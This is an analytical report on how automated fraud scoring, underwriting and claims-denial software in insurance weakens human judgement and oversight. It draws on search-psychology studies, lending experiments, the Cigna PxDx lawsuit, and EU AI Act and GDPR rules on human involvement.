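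These people still knew what cancer looks like. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two parts of performance. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before saying a target is there. When targets were rare, sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies reported the most extreme results and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Professionals showed the effect as much as novices did.

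If the same happens in insurance, the model will affect its two groups of readers differently. Caruso and colleagues compared searches in which 40% to 60% of images contained a target with searches in which 1% to 30% did. Investigators who move from a caseload with 2% fraud to one with 40% would see a similar change, so they may become more willing to call a given claim fraudulent. The 1,800 honest customers in the flagged pile would then be more likely to be wrongly judged fraudulent.

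For the adjusters, fraud falls only from 2% to 0.8%. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moved roughly in line with the change in percentage points, and by that measure this drop would be almost harmless. But few of their studies tested rates below 1%, and other evidence suggests that people are much worse at finding very rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The clinic's 300 frauds, about 0.3% of the unflagged claims, fall between those two thresholds. A scheme with fewer than about 145 unflagged claims would be as rare as the items that players mostly missed.

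An adjuster reads a file for several minutes instead of glancing at a picture, so these figures may overstate how often she would miss fraud. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) also found that many misses come from answering too quickly, and that people readily avoid them when they can correct their answers. An adjuster can reopen a file until the insurer pays, but she has little reason to do so if a low score has already led her to believe that the claim is probably fine.

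### Networks that only software can see

One reply is that insurers no longer need people to recognise fraud, because software does it better. The strongest evidence comes from link analysis, which looks for connections between claims. When a claims handler at Zurich's British business enters a claim, a platform made by the software company Quantexa picks out the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors involved. Zurich (2025) says the platform checks these against other insurers' claims, a register of known fraudsters and company records, then shows the handler a diagram of the connections.

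Even the most experienced adjuster could not find such connections by reading one file. In the South African case of the four funeral claims for one dead woman, ITWeb reports that Veritas also linked the claims to a doctor and a funeral parlour associated with 25 other claims.

Zurich's results are encouraging, but the figures all come from the company and count only the fraud it found. Celent's *Zurich UK* (2026), a summary of an award-winning project, credits the platform with £4 million of newly identified fraud in its first nine weeks, about twice the effect of the system it replaced. According to TechRadar, Zurich found 4,359 fraudulent claims in the latest twelve months, up from 3,562 in 2022. The platform may not explain much of that increase, because it went live only in October 2025 and fraud itself may have grown.

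Nobody knows how much fraud link analysis missed. *Unmasking fraud*, an announcement by Verisk, which sells fraud-detection software, repeats an industry estimate that British insurers may fail to detect about as much fraud as they find. Without investigating some claims at random, an insurer cannot check that estimate or tell whether link analysis has reduced the share of fraud that goes undetected among its own claims.

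Link analysis also has fewer connections to examine when a customer acts alone. For example, a man who really was burgled and adds a camera to the list of stolen goods has no accomplices to trace. Exaggerated losses were the most common type of fraud that British insurers detected in 2025, with 26,900 of 93,900 cases, according to LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. Zurich's claims fraud team uses both people and technology, and its head, Scott Clayton, said he "would take the people over technology every day", according to Insurance Post's *Zurich’s Clayton says let tech guide your fraud teams*.

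### Fraudsters who change their methods

A model learns from past frauds, so people may be needed to recognise new ones. LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025* reports that the insurer says fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggerated bills for damage, repairs and hire cars. Yet across British insurers, detected cases of contrived incidents and losses rose by 30% in 2025. Fraudsters may be treating Aviva differently, or insurers may be investigating different kinds of claims. Counts of detected fraud cannot show which explanation is right, because they depend on what insurers investigate.

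Aviva also reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and altered documents. According to TechRadar, Zurich found such evidence in one in five fake claims, a share that excludes fakes nobody caught. *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports an October 2026 warning from industry executives that AI-generated claims were outpacing insurers' defences.

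These tools make some of the red flags that adjusters learned from experience less reliable. Damage that does not fit the collision used to be a useful sign of fraud, but a fraudster can now generate a picture in which it fits. SAS (2026), which sells software for detecting such images, made several examples, including an entirely synthetic crash on an English street and a real car with a fabricated crack in its windscreen. The company says that people often miss small alterations.

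SAS's pictures show that forgery is easy, but they don't measure how often adjusters accept forged photographs. Its survey with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners doesn't measure this either. No respondent from the insurance industry felt more than moderately prepared for AI-assisted fraud, but the survey measured confidence, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own ability. A proper test would give adjusters a mix of genuine and fabricated photographs, then count the fakes they accepted and the genuine ones they rejected. It would also compare experienced adjusters with recruits, since years of examining real damage may not help them spot a convincing fake.

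Insurers can also use software to examine images, but it has the same weakness as a fraud score. If nobody detects a forgery, the insurer files it as a genuine photograph and may later train the software on it. An adjuster can still check a claim against evidence outside the file by inspecting the car, ringing the garage or asking a neighbour whether there was a crash. These skills matter more as photographs become less trustworthy, and an insurer that settles claims from photographs alone gives its staff no practice in them.

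No insurer or researcher appears to have measured fraud investigators' skill before and after a model began choosing their cases. Insurers publish how much fraud they detect, but that figure combines the work of the model and the investigators. It could rise for years while the investigators got worse at finding fraud without the model.

### Random referrals

An insurer can break the feedback loop by sending its investigators a random sample of unflagged claims, much as life insurers use hold-out samples. At the invented insurer, investigators who checked 1,000 unflagged claims would find about eight frauds. If they found exactly eight, the total among the 97,000 unflagged claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 340 to 1,500, because chance has a large effect on such a small count. The insurer would still learn that its model was missing hundreds of frauds.

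The check would cost more than the frauds it caught were worth. The average detected fraud in Britain is worth £14,300, according to LBC, so eight would be worth about £114,000, or £114 for each claim investigated. A thorough investigation could easily cost more than that. The benefit would be larger if one of the eight led investigators to the clinic and its 300 claims, but a single sample could miss the clinic.

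The estimate also depends on the investigators' skill. If the sample contains eight frauds and they recognise only four, the insurer will conclude that its model misses half as many frauds as it really does. Investigators may well miss some, because the model has not been sending them these kinds of fraud.

Mixing the random claims with the flagged ones, and hiding which is which, would help keep investigators from assuming that the random claims are honest. The combined pile would be about 30% fraud and would give investigators 992 ordinary claims to compare with the suspicious ones. The baggage experiment suggests that such a mixture helps people learn, but nobody appears to have tested whether it preserves fraud investigators' skill. Nearly all the customers in the random sample would be innocent, so the insurer should begin with checks they would hardly notice, such as confirming an invoice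 with the garage.

### Seeded test cases

Airports use threat image projection to show screeners more threats than they would otherwise see. The software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener at once if she has spotted it. Many countries require it, and screeners whose monthly results fall too low have to take more training. An insurer could similarly put fabricated claims into its adjusters' queues. Five among every hundred unflagged claims would raise the share of fraud from under 1% to about 5.5%.

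*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the searches contained a T. When the researchers added 50 searches that each contained one, and told the students whether they had found it, the students also found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms.

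The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved on each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in the extra searches, with little evidence of improvement on a letter that never appeared. An insurer that seeded only staged crashes might make its adjusters better at finding staged crashes but no better at spotting forged invoices. It would have to keep adding new kinds of fraud, which requires someone who knows what they look like.

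Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told the result of every search, perhaps because they were so often reminded that there was no target. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback on the extra cases, especially the missed ones. An insurer could therefore tell an adjuster when she misses a seeded fraud, but not each time she correctly pays an honest claim.

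Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, but much of the performance data is secret. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms in earlier experiments. At an insurer, a false alarm means investigating an honest customer, so the insurer should count false alarms as well as the frauds its adjusters catch.

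### Judgement before the score

Zurich's handlers see the platform's rating while they decide whether to refer a claim. An insurer could instead have an adjuster write down "pay" or "refer", with a short reason, before the rating appears. Recording a decision first reduced overreliance in the short experiments that de Jong reviewed, though none of that evidence came from a fraud unit.

The insurer could also use the record to find claims that an adjuster suspects but the model scores low. Investigating them would produce labels that the insurer would not get by following the model. If several adjusters agree on a claim before seeing its score, their agreement is the independent evidence that De-Arteaga's method needs. Over time, the insurer could see whether an adjuster's first judgements were getting worse, which it cannot tell from decisions she made after seeing the score.

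For the comparison to be fair, the insurer should judge an adjuster on what was in the file. She cannot know that a claimant's solicitor appears in 25 suspicious claims at other companies, so missing that connection does not mean she has lost her skill. Asking for her view on a random sample of claims each week is probably more realistic than asking for it on every claim.

Insurers can also use AI to prepare the file and leave people to decide whether a claim is suspicious. In *Claims AI's safest first win* (Green, 2026), the consultant Rob Galbraith recommends letting software gather information from the eight or twelve sources an adjuster might otherwise search, while she decides what to do next. She sees no score, but a summary of the file can also influence her. If it leaves out that the claimant changed his account of the crash, she won't know to be suspicious, so she needs to read some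 of the original documents herself.

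## Underwriting desks with fewer routine files and fewer trainees

Automated acceptance keeps ordinary applications away from underwriters, much as fraud models keep ordinary claims away from investigators. Experienced underwriters get less practice at work they already know, but trainees lose more, because managers used to give beginners the easy applications.

### How trainees gained authority

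Commercial insurers limit what an underwriter may do alone through department-wide written guidelines and individual authority letters, according to *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters* (Larzelere, 2021). An underwriter's manager normally sets the limits in her letter to match her experience.

For example, a recruit might join a team that insures shops. For the first few months, she drafts decisions and a senior colleague signs them. Then she gets a letter that lets her accept shops worth up to £250,000 on her own. When a bakery worth £400,000 applies, she refers it to her manager with a recommendation, and he asks why she hasn't mentioned the flat above the ovens. After a year of sound decisions, he raises her limit to £1 million. Some years later, she answers other people's referrals.

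The rules leave room for judgement even on small files. Larzelere gives the example of a guideline that allows a discount of up to 10%, which the underwriter should grant only if the risk deserves it. A trainee learns which shops deserve a discount by deciding on dozens of them and hearing where her manager disagrees.

Automated acceptance removes the files below a trainee underwriter's first authority limit, because these are small, standard risks, the easiest to settle by rule. Every remaining file then exceeds the trainee's authority, and the manager loses the record of small decisions once used to judge when to raise the limit.

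Some insurers can now give software its own authority limit. In July 2026 hyperexponential (2026), a London software company, launched an agent that can turn a broker's email into a priced quote. One of its modes lets it move work forward without a person wherever the insurer's rules, confidence thresholds and authority limits allow. At the launch, the agent priced a cyber risk in under three minutes.

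Some of the work that trainees are losing, such as copying a shop's turnover from one form to another, taught them very little. Commercial underwriters spend about 17% of their week on manual administration, retyping data and finding their way around computer systems, according to *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (2026), a survey of 350 underwriters published by hyperexponential.

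### What underwriters and consultants report

The survey covered senior commercial underwriters in Britain and the United States in June 2026. An independent research firm carried it out, but hyperexponential, which sells software to the departments surveyed, paid for it.

The company says that 44% of underwriters most feared that senior colleagues would leave without passing on their judgement. *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* (Rosanes, 2026) instead gives 44% as the share who put this among their top three worries. Another 40% worried that AI would decide too early and weaken underwriters' craft. With 350 respondents, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Only 15% said their firm had found a way to capture what its best underwriters know. Technology for coaching and passing on knowledge gets 8% of planned investment, the least of any category.

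These answers are opinions, and none came from a trainee. The main worry also applies to insurers without AI, which would lose their veterans' judgement if those veterans retired without training anyone.

Of the surveyed underwriters who use AI, 51% said its greatest contribution was saving time on administration, and only 21% said it had improved their decisions. This suggests that in commercial underwriting AI has mostly taken over clerical work, and that much of the feared loss of judgement is still to come. The share of respondents who saw being replaced by AI as an urgent issue fell from 18% in 2024 to 5% in 2026.

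For an earlier thesis, Larzelere surveyed 46 commercial liability underwriters, whom he chose himself, about the predictive models their companies had introduced. They often used a model's result even when they disagreed with it, which frustrated them. Most still underwrote as they had before, but a sizeable group spent less time underwriting because they expected the model to overrule them. Those underwriters were getting less practice even though they still handled the files.

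Consultancies make stronger claims about trainees. BCG forecasts that AI will shrink entry-level roles and "collapse the apprenticeship model". PwC says automating claims intake, policy processing and data entry is already starting to eliminate the jobs in which people learned the business. An industry report covered in Insurance Business' *Soft market, fragile systems and agentic AI* warns that retirements and the automation of junior tasks could together destroy the "apprenticeship ladder". *Is AI decimating the insurance sector's training ground?* (Hughes, 2026) introduces a podcast on the subject by the trade magazine Insurance Post.

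BCG and PwC sell advice on reorganising a workforce, and neither counts trainee underwriters before and after automation. Official employment statistics would be better evidence if they separated beginners from experienced staff. Even a clear fall in hiring would not be enough to show that automation was the cause, because insurers also have reason to hire fewer people when premiums are falling, as they were in commercial insurance in 2026.

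### Harder cases for beginners

Automation might instead let trainees start on interesting work sooner. At one commercial insurer that PwC describes, AI tools cut underwriting assistants' data entry. The company then gave them responsibility for more of the process from start to finish and made the job a route to higher underwriting posts. A life insurer that had separate teams for simple and complex cases expected to automate much of the simple work, so it is designing a new path for recruits with simulations, rotations and AI-assisted learning. PwC names neither company and reports no results for the trainees.

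Underwriters in hyperexponential's survey wanted to halve their administrative work and spend the time saved on brokers, reviewing the portfolio and coaching juniors. Whether they can depends on their employers, who may prefer them to handle more applications.

Opinions differ on who benefits from the software. Hamilton (2026), who works for Cytora, a company that sells AI to insurers, is optimistic in *AI will amplify rather than replace underwriting expertise*. Joel Raedeke, chief technology officer of the claims company Crawford, also thinks AI makes experts more valuable, but he is less hopeful about beginners. In Snape's *Crawford CTO warns AI could weaken insurance talent pipelines*, he says that newcomers "don't know what good looks like" and may do bad work at scale without recognising it. Crawford found that AI-generated code was very useful to senior engineers but not a good tool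 for junior ones.

These views are compatible if the outcome depends on how a trainee uses the tool, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers. A trainee who works through ten difficult files with a good mentor may well learn more than one who approves a hundred easy ones. But she also needs to know what an ordinary file looks like, and her mentor needs time to explain it.

BCG, PwC and hyperexponential do not report how long recruits take to become competent, with or without AI, so their publications do not show whether AI changes that time. An insurer could measure it by giving trainees the same set of old files every six months, without the software, and recording when their decisions become about as good as those of experienced colleagues. Recording when trainees reach a certain authority limit would not be reliable. Managers might raise limits sooner because the software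 catches mistakes, even if the trainees know less than their predecessors did.

### When software makes better decisions

This effort would be hard to justify if models made better decisions than people. Insurers have published little that tests this directly, but lenders make a similar decision when they accept an applicant and set a price, and some have run experiments.

The largest of these took place at an American company that buys car loans from dealers. From 2013, it assigned each application at random to either its human underwriters or a program that made the whole decision. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

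These are relative differences. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented at a Federal Reserve conference in 2021, about two million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans. Loans made by people earned a profit of 26.4%, and loans made by the program earned 2.7 percentage points more. The program's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies about 21.9%, compared with 23.5% for people. Many loans were still running, so part of the profit was an estimate, but the program's profit was also 2.5 points higher on the nearly 19,000 loans whose outcomes were fully known.

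Jansen and colleagues found that people did about as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results got much worse, while the program's stayed fairly stable. This weakens the case for insurers' plans to automate simple files and leave the hard ones to people.

However, complex loans in this study were those whose default was hard to predict from the data. An insurance file can instead be complex because a doctor's letter contradicts the prescription record, and somebody may have to telephone the doctor. The experiment does not show who would handle that file better.

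Some of the gap also reflects how the lender paid its staff. The lender charged risky borrowers a higher interest rate on loans above 125% of the car's value. The higher rate made its bid less attractive to the dealer, so underwriters had a reason to favour risky loans just below 125%. Three years later, the program's loans just below that threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, noted that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. She asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate. If so, a different pay scheme could have closed part of the gap. She also noted that the researchers had no data on rejected applicants, which they needed to check that the underwriters and the program had received similar applications.

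The underwriters were still deciding about half of the applications, so the experiment compared software with people in regular practice. People who had stopped practising would presumably have done worse. The software's advantage over practised underwriters strengthens the case for using it on everyday loans, but the lender could measure that advantage only because it still had working underwriters. Jansen and colleagues wrote in their slides that complete automation "risks the loss of human expertise", a risk the experiment was not designed to test.

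### When human discretion helps

Insurers can also let people adjust a model's decision. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The companies subscribed to a service whose model scored each customer and suggested a credit limit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

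Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among companies with the slider than among those without it. The benefit came from private firms without social media accounts, for which the model had little data. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. Lenders with the slider did worse with customers that many suppliers competed for. They also won more orders from these customers, so they may have accepted the extra risk deliberately.

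Both groups had the model, so the experiment measured what people could add to it, not whether they could replace it. Two months is also short, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the service. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people helped where they knew something the model did not. They also adjusted limits more for newer customers. Lenders told the researchers that they investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions from them to learn from.

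How critically people assess a recommendation may matter too. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment with loan officers, which he discusses in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Larzelere's underwriters accepted results they thought were wrong, so they might have needed similar encouragement more than extra training.

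### A lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2025) describes a lending company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang whose loan officers assessed small businesses from 2016 to 2020. In 2021 the company handed every decision to an AI system. After regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the expected losses on their loans, so the model rejected too many applications for the company to keep growing. From the middle of 2023, people made the final decisions again, with advice from the model. The company used new employees for this and did not bring back its earlier loan officers.

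The new officers did not beat the model on average. Chen and colleagues compared the profit from the officers' decisions on loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit from following the model's recommendations. The average shortfall was about 0.5% of the amount lent, though the median difference was close to zero and the officers did better than the model on 52% of loans. This measure is a poor guide to how much the company gained from the extra business. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans that the officers approved.

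The officers did better when they used information the model lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayments. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, were behind on their targets or were tired. They also did worse in industries they had not dealt with before, which suggests experience mattered.

This case shows that a company can remove its experts and still need people when the rules change. Nobody compared the old loan officers with the new ones, so we don't know whether the old ones would have done better.

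### From loans to insurance

Lending experiments are good evidence that software can outperform experienced people on common decisions with plenty of past data. Underwriting motor insurance for ordinary drivers or life insurance for healthy forty-year-olds is that kind of decision. An insurer would struggle to justify giving thousands of customers a worse price to keep an underwriter in practice.

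The results carry over less well to policies whose outcomes take longer to emerge. A car lender learns within about three years that many of its loans were bad and can correct its model, while a life insurer may wait decades. Insurers can also lose far more on a single decision. A lender cannot lose much more than it lent, but a business that pays £5,000 for liability insurance could cause an injury that costs the insurer £5 million. An average over thousands of small loans would not reveal whether a model that is slightly better overall occasionally accepts such a business at too low a premium.

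Models have no data on new risks, such as fires in the first warehouse to store thousands of electric bicycle batteries. An underwriter can ask how the batteries are stacked and talk to a fire engineer. She may still get the price wrong, since she has no experience of such a warehouse either, but she can recognise that the usual price is based on a different kind of building.

Changed conditions can also make old data misleading. Suppose doctors begin to prescribe a diabetes drug for weight loss. A life insurer's model trained on older records would classify the new patients as diabetics and charge them too much. An underwriter who reads whole files may notice that some applicants taking the drug have normal blood sugar, and the insurer can then correct the model.

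The objection therefore justifies letting many underwriters, but not all, stop pricing routine files. An insurer needs enough people who can investigate unfamiliar risks, notice when the model has gone out of date and take over if the model has to be withdrawn. This group may be small, but its members will retire, so the insurer also has to train successors.

### Hold-out samples in life insurance

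Life insurers already have a reason to keep people deciding routine files. Accelerated underwriting, the fast route without medical tests, puts some applicants in the wrong risk class, and insurers use hold-out samples to estimate how many extra deaths to expect as a result, which is called mortality slippage. RGA's *Measuring mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* says insurers should expect some slippage whenever they ask for less evidence, and that the difficulty is measuring it. Deaths come too slowly to help with this, and Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting* notes that after a decade the American programmes still lacked enough credible data on them.

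An insurer picks its hold-out applicants only after they have qualified for the fast route. It then tests them and compares the risk class an underwriter chooses with the one they would otherwise have got. People tend to answer health questions more honestly when they expect tests, which Society of Actuaries (2019) calls the sentinel effect. Hold-out applicants fill in the form before they are picked, so the comparison can identify smokers who didn't disclose their smoking because they expected no test.

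An alternative is the post-issue audit, in which the insurer sells the policy and then obtains the customer's medical records. Munich Re explains that this only approximates full underwriting, but the insurer may be able to cancel the policy if the customer seriously misrepresented her health. A speaker in InsuranceNewsNet's *LIMRA panelists suggest best practices for accelerated underwriting* called hold-outs the "gold standard" and recommended using both methods.

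Suppose a life insurer has 20,000 applicants a year who qualify for the fast route, and its underwriters fully assess 1,000 of them. They agree with the software on 900. Another 80 belong in a class with 25% higher mortality, and 20 belong in one with 200% higher mortality, mostly because they smoke and didn't say so. Assuming that everyone in the sample would otherwise have had the same expected mortality, the slippage is:

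(80 × 0.25 + 20 × 2.00) ÷ 1,000 = 0.06

The insurer should therefore expect 6% more deaths among the customers it accepted without tests than it has priced for. Two-thirds of the excess comes from the 20 serious cases. Because there are so few, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 4% and 8%. That range is narrow enough to show that the prices need correcting.

### Whether the audit also keeps people in practice

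The hypothetical insurer has ten underwriters. Before the fast route, they assessed all 20,000 of these applicants each year, or 2,000 each. Now each underwriter assesses 100 a year, about two a week, plus any that the software refers to people. Each used to see about 40 of the serious cases a year and now sees two.

Two ordinary files a week might be enough to keep an experienced underwriter in practice. Some of the evidence on skill decay suggests that a little practice does much to maintain a skill, although that evidence comes from physical tasks. But a trainee who saw two files a week, or about 100 a year, would need 20 years to see as many of them as her predecessor saw in one.

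Real samples may offer even less practice. The Society of Actuaries' *Accelerated Underwriting* reports that by the end of 2023, Munich Re had collected hold-out and audit results for just over 33,000 people in 30 programmes over 11 years. That averages about 1,100 files per programme in total, roughly what the invented insurer examines in one year.

The insurer also chooses a sample size that gives a reliable estimate, regardless of how much practice its staff need. If its business doubled, 1,000 files would still give about the same accuracy. If managers accepted a rougher estimate, they could cut the sample to 500 and halve everyone's practice. They may be tempted to, since audits are unpopular. Pacific Life Re's *Post-issue sampling* (2025) calls them the "broccoli of life insurance" because everyone agrees they are beneficial but nobody wants more of them.

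Hold-out files don't necessarily give underwriters practice in the skill the insurer most needs to keep. For example, a laboratory can find traces of tobacco in a urine sample, and reading the result takes little judgement. Munich Re also expects monitoring in Canada to rely more on digital laboratory results and prescription histories. That would spare applicants a blood draw, but the insurer could then run much of the audit with software, which would still measure slippage without giving underwriters any practice.

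When a file requires judgement, the audit depends on the underwriters' skill, just as random checks on unflagged claims depend on the investigators' skill. If the underwriters missed half of the 20 serious cases, the estimated slippage would fall from 6% to 4%. Nobody would notice the error, because the insurer treats the class the underwriter assigns as the correct answer.

The insurer could change this at modest cost by hiding the software's class until the underwriter has chosen her own, and by having a second underwriter independently assess one file in five. If the two underwriters disagree about an applicant's liver tests, they can discuss the file while the evidence is still fresh. Testing underwriters on old files with known answers, like the seeded test cases in fraud work, would show whether anyone's judgement was slipping.

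It could also divide the files unevenly. If two trainees each assessed 400 of the 1,000 files, the eight experienced underwriters would have 25 each. The trainees would see four times as many ordinary applicants as under an equal split, but their inexperience could distort the audit, so a senior colleague would have to assess their files too. Those 800 extra assessments a year would be a significant expense for a department that adopted the fast route partly to save on underwriting. The money would come out of a training budget, because the audit alone doesn't require the extra assessments.

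## Legal responsibility for automated decisions and the person who signs them

An insurer has a stronger reason to pay for its staff to practice judging files if the law requires them to be able to do it. Most laws on automated decisions require a person somewhere in the process, but few require that person to keep their skills up. A dispute over American medical bills has raised the question of how much that person has to do.

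### Denials signed in batches

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review bills for certain tests and treatments after patients have had them. Software checks whether the diagnosis code on the bill is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. PxDx does not look for fraud or decide whom to insure, but few insurers' sign-off procedures are publicly documented in such detail.

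ProPublica, which investigated the process with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

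One of the patients, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Another medical director upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The doctor who handled the appeal had apparently consulted the records and still made a poor decision, so more time would not have prevented every mistake. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so its doctors would seldom learn that a denial was wrong.

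PxDx is weak evidence that automation erodes skill, because it does not seem to have replaced careful reviews. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed it, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim used to cost Cigna more than paying it. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, it was paying every claim for that test without looking at the file. It expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna's doctors may have been able to judge such claims, but if the reported times are right, they had no chance to use that ability.

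### Cigna's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna says that the reporting misrepresents the process. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for common, relatively low-cost procedures. In a fact sheet, Cigna adds that PxDx covers only about 50 procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are approved and paid automatically, and that no one is denied treatment, since the review happens after the treatment. The company also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

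In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says that the doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. A doctor could use this information to confirm quickly that two codes don't match, but not to discover that the clinic had entered the wrong diagnosis or that the patient's symptoms justified the test.

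Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of their case continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because medical directors used the PxDx algorithm. The judge held that the plans' plain language does not allow an algorithm to make the decision, even if "a medical director pushes the button".

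The judge also considered a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to refuse care as medically unnecessary. If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they could not even oversee the algorithm. But he dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna also showed that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx.

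By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. Neither court has yet established how the doctors reviewed the claims.

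In May 2023, a US House committee asked Cigna how often patients appealed and won, according to a follow-up by ProPublica. Maryland's insurance regulator had already said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and according to the fact sheet, it involves no artificial intelligence. The California statute applies to denials whatever technology the insurer uses, so the label may not help Cigna much there, but it could matter a great deal under European law.

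### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its preamble says the definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably not cover a process that compares codes with a list, or the logic trees of MiDAS, even though a person can approve the results of such simple software just as carelessly as those of a neural network.

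The strictest duties apply to uses that the Act lists as high-risk. For insurers, these are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, such as a model that puts life insurance applicants into risk classes. The list omits car and home insurance pricing, as well as claims handling by private insurers.

In most cases, the Act's strictest duties also do not apply to fraud detection. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and its preamble adds that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. A life insurer may therefore have to arrange formal oversight for a model that raises a customer's premium, but not for one that leads investigators to suspect her of fraud.

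Article 14 requires developers to design systems on the list so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not achieve much, however, since training and instructions failed to prevent the bias in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

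Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in it. An underwriter who was competent in 2027 but can no longer read a medical file in 2032 would presumably not meet this requirement, so the Act implies that companies must maintain their overseers' skills. But it sets no test, minimum amount of practice or interval for checking, so an insurer could try to satisfy the requirement with a course certificate.

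These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, including life and health insurance.

Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to many automated insurance decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the customer explicitly consents or if another law permits it. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. The conditions are stricter for health data, which life insurers use routinely.

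An insurer can avoid Article 22 by having a person genuinely take part in the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose adjusters refuse nearly every claim with a high fraud score may be making automated decisions, even though an adjuster signs each letter. Article 22 thus requires someone who can judge the case today, without telling the insurer how to maintain that ability over the next ten years.

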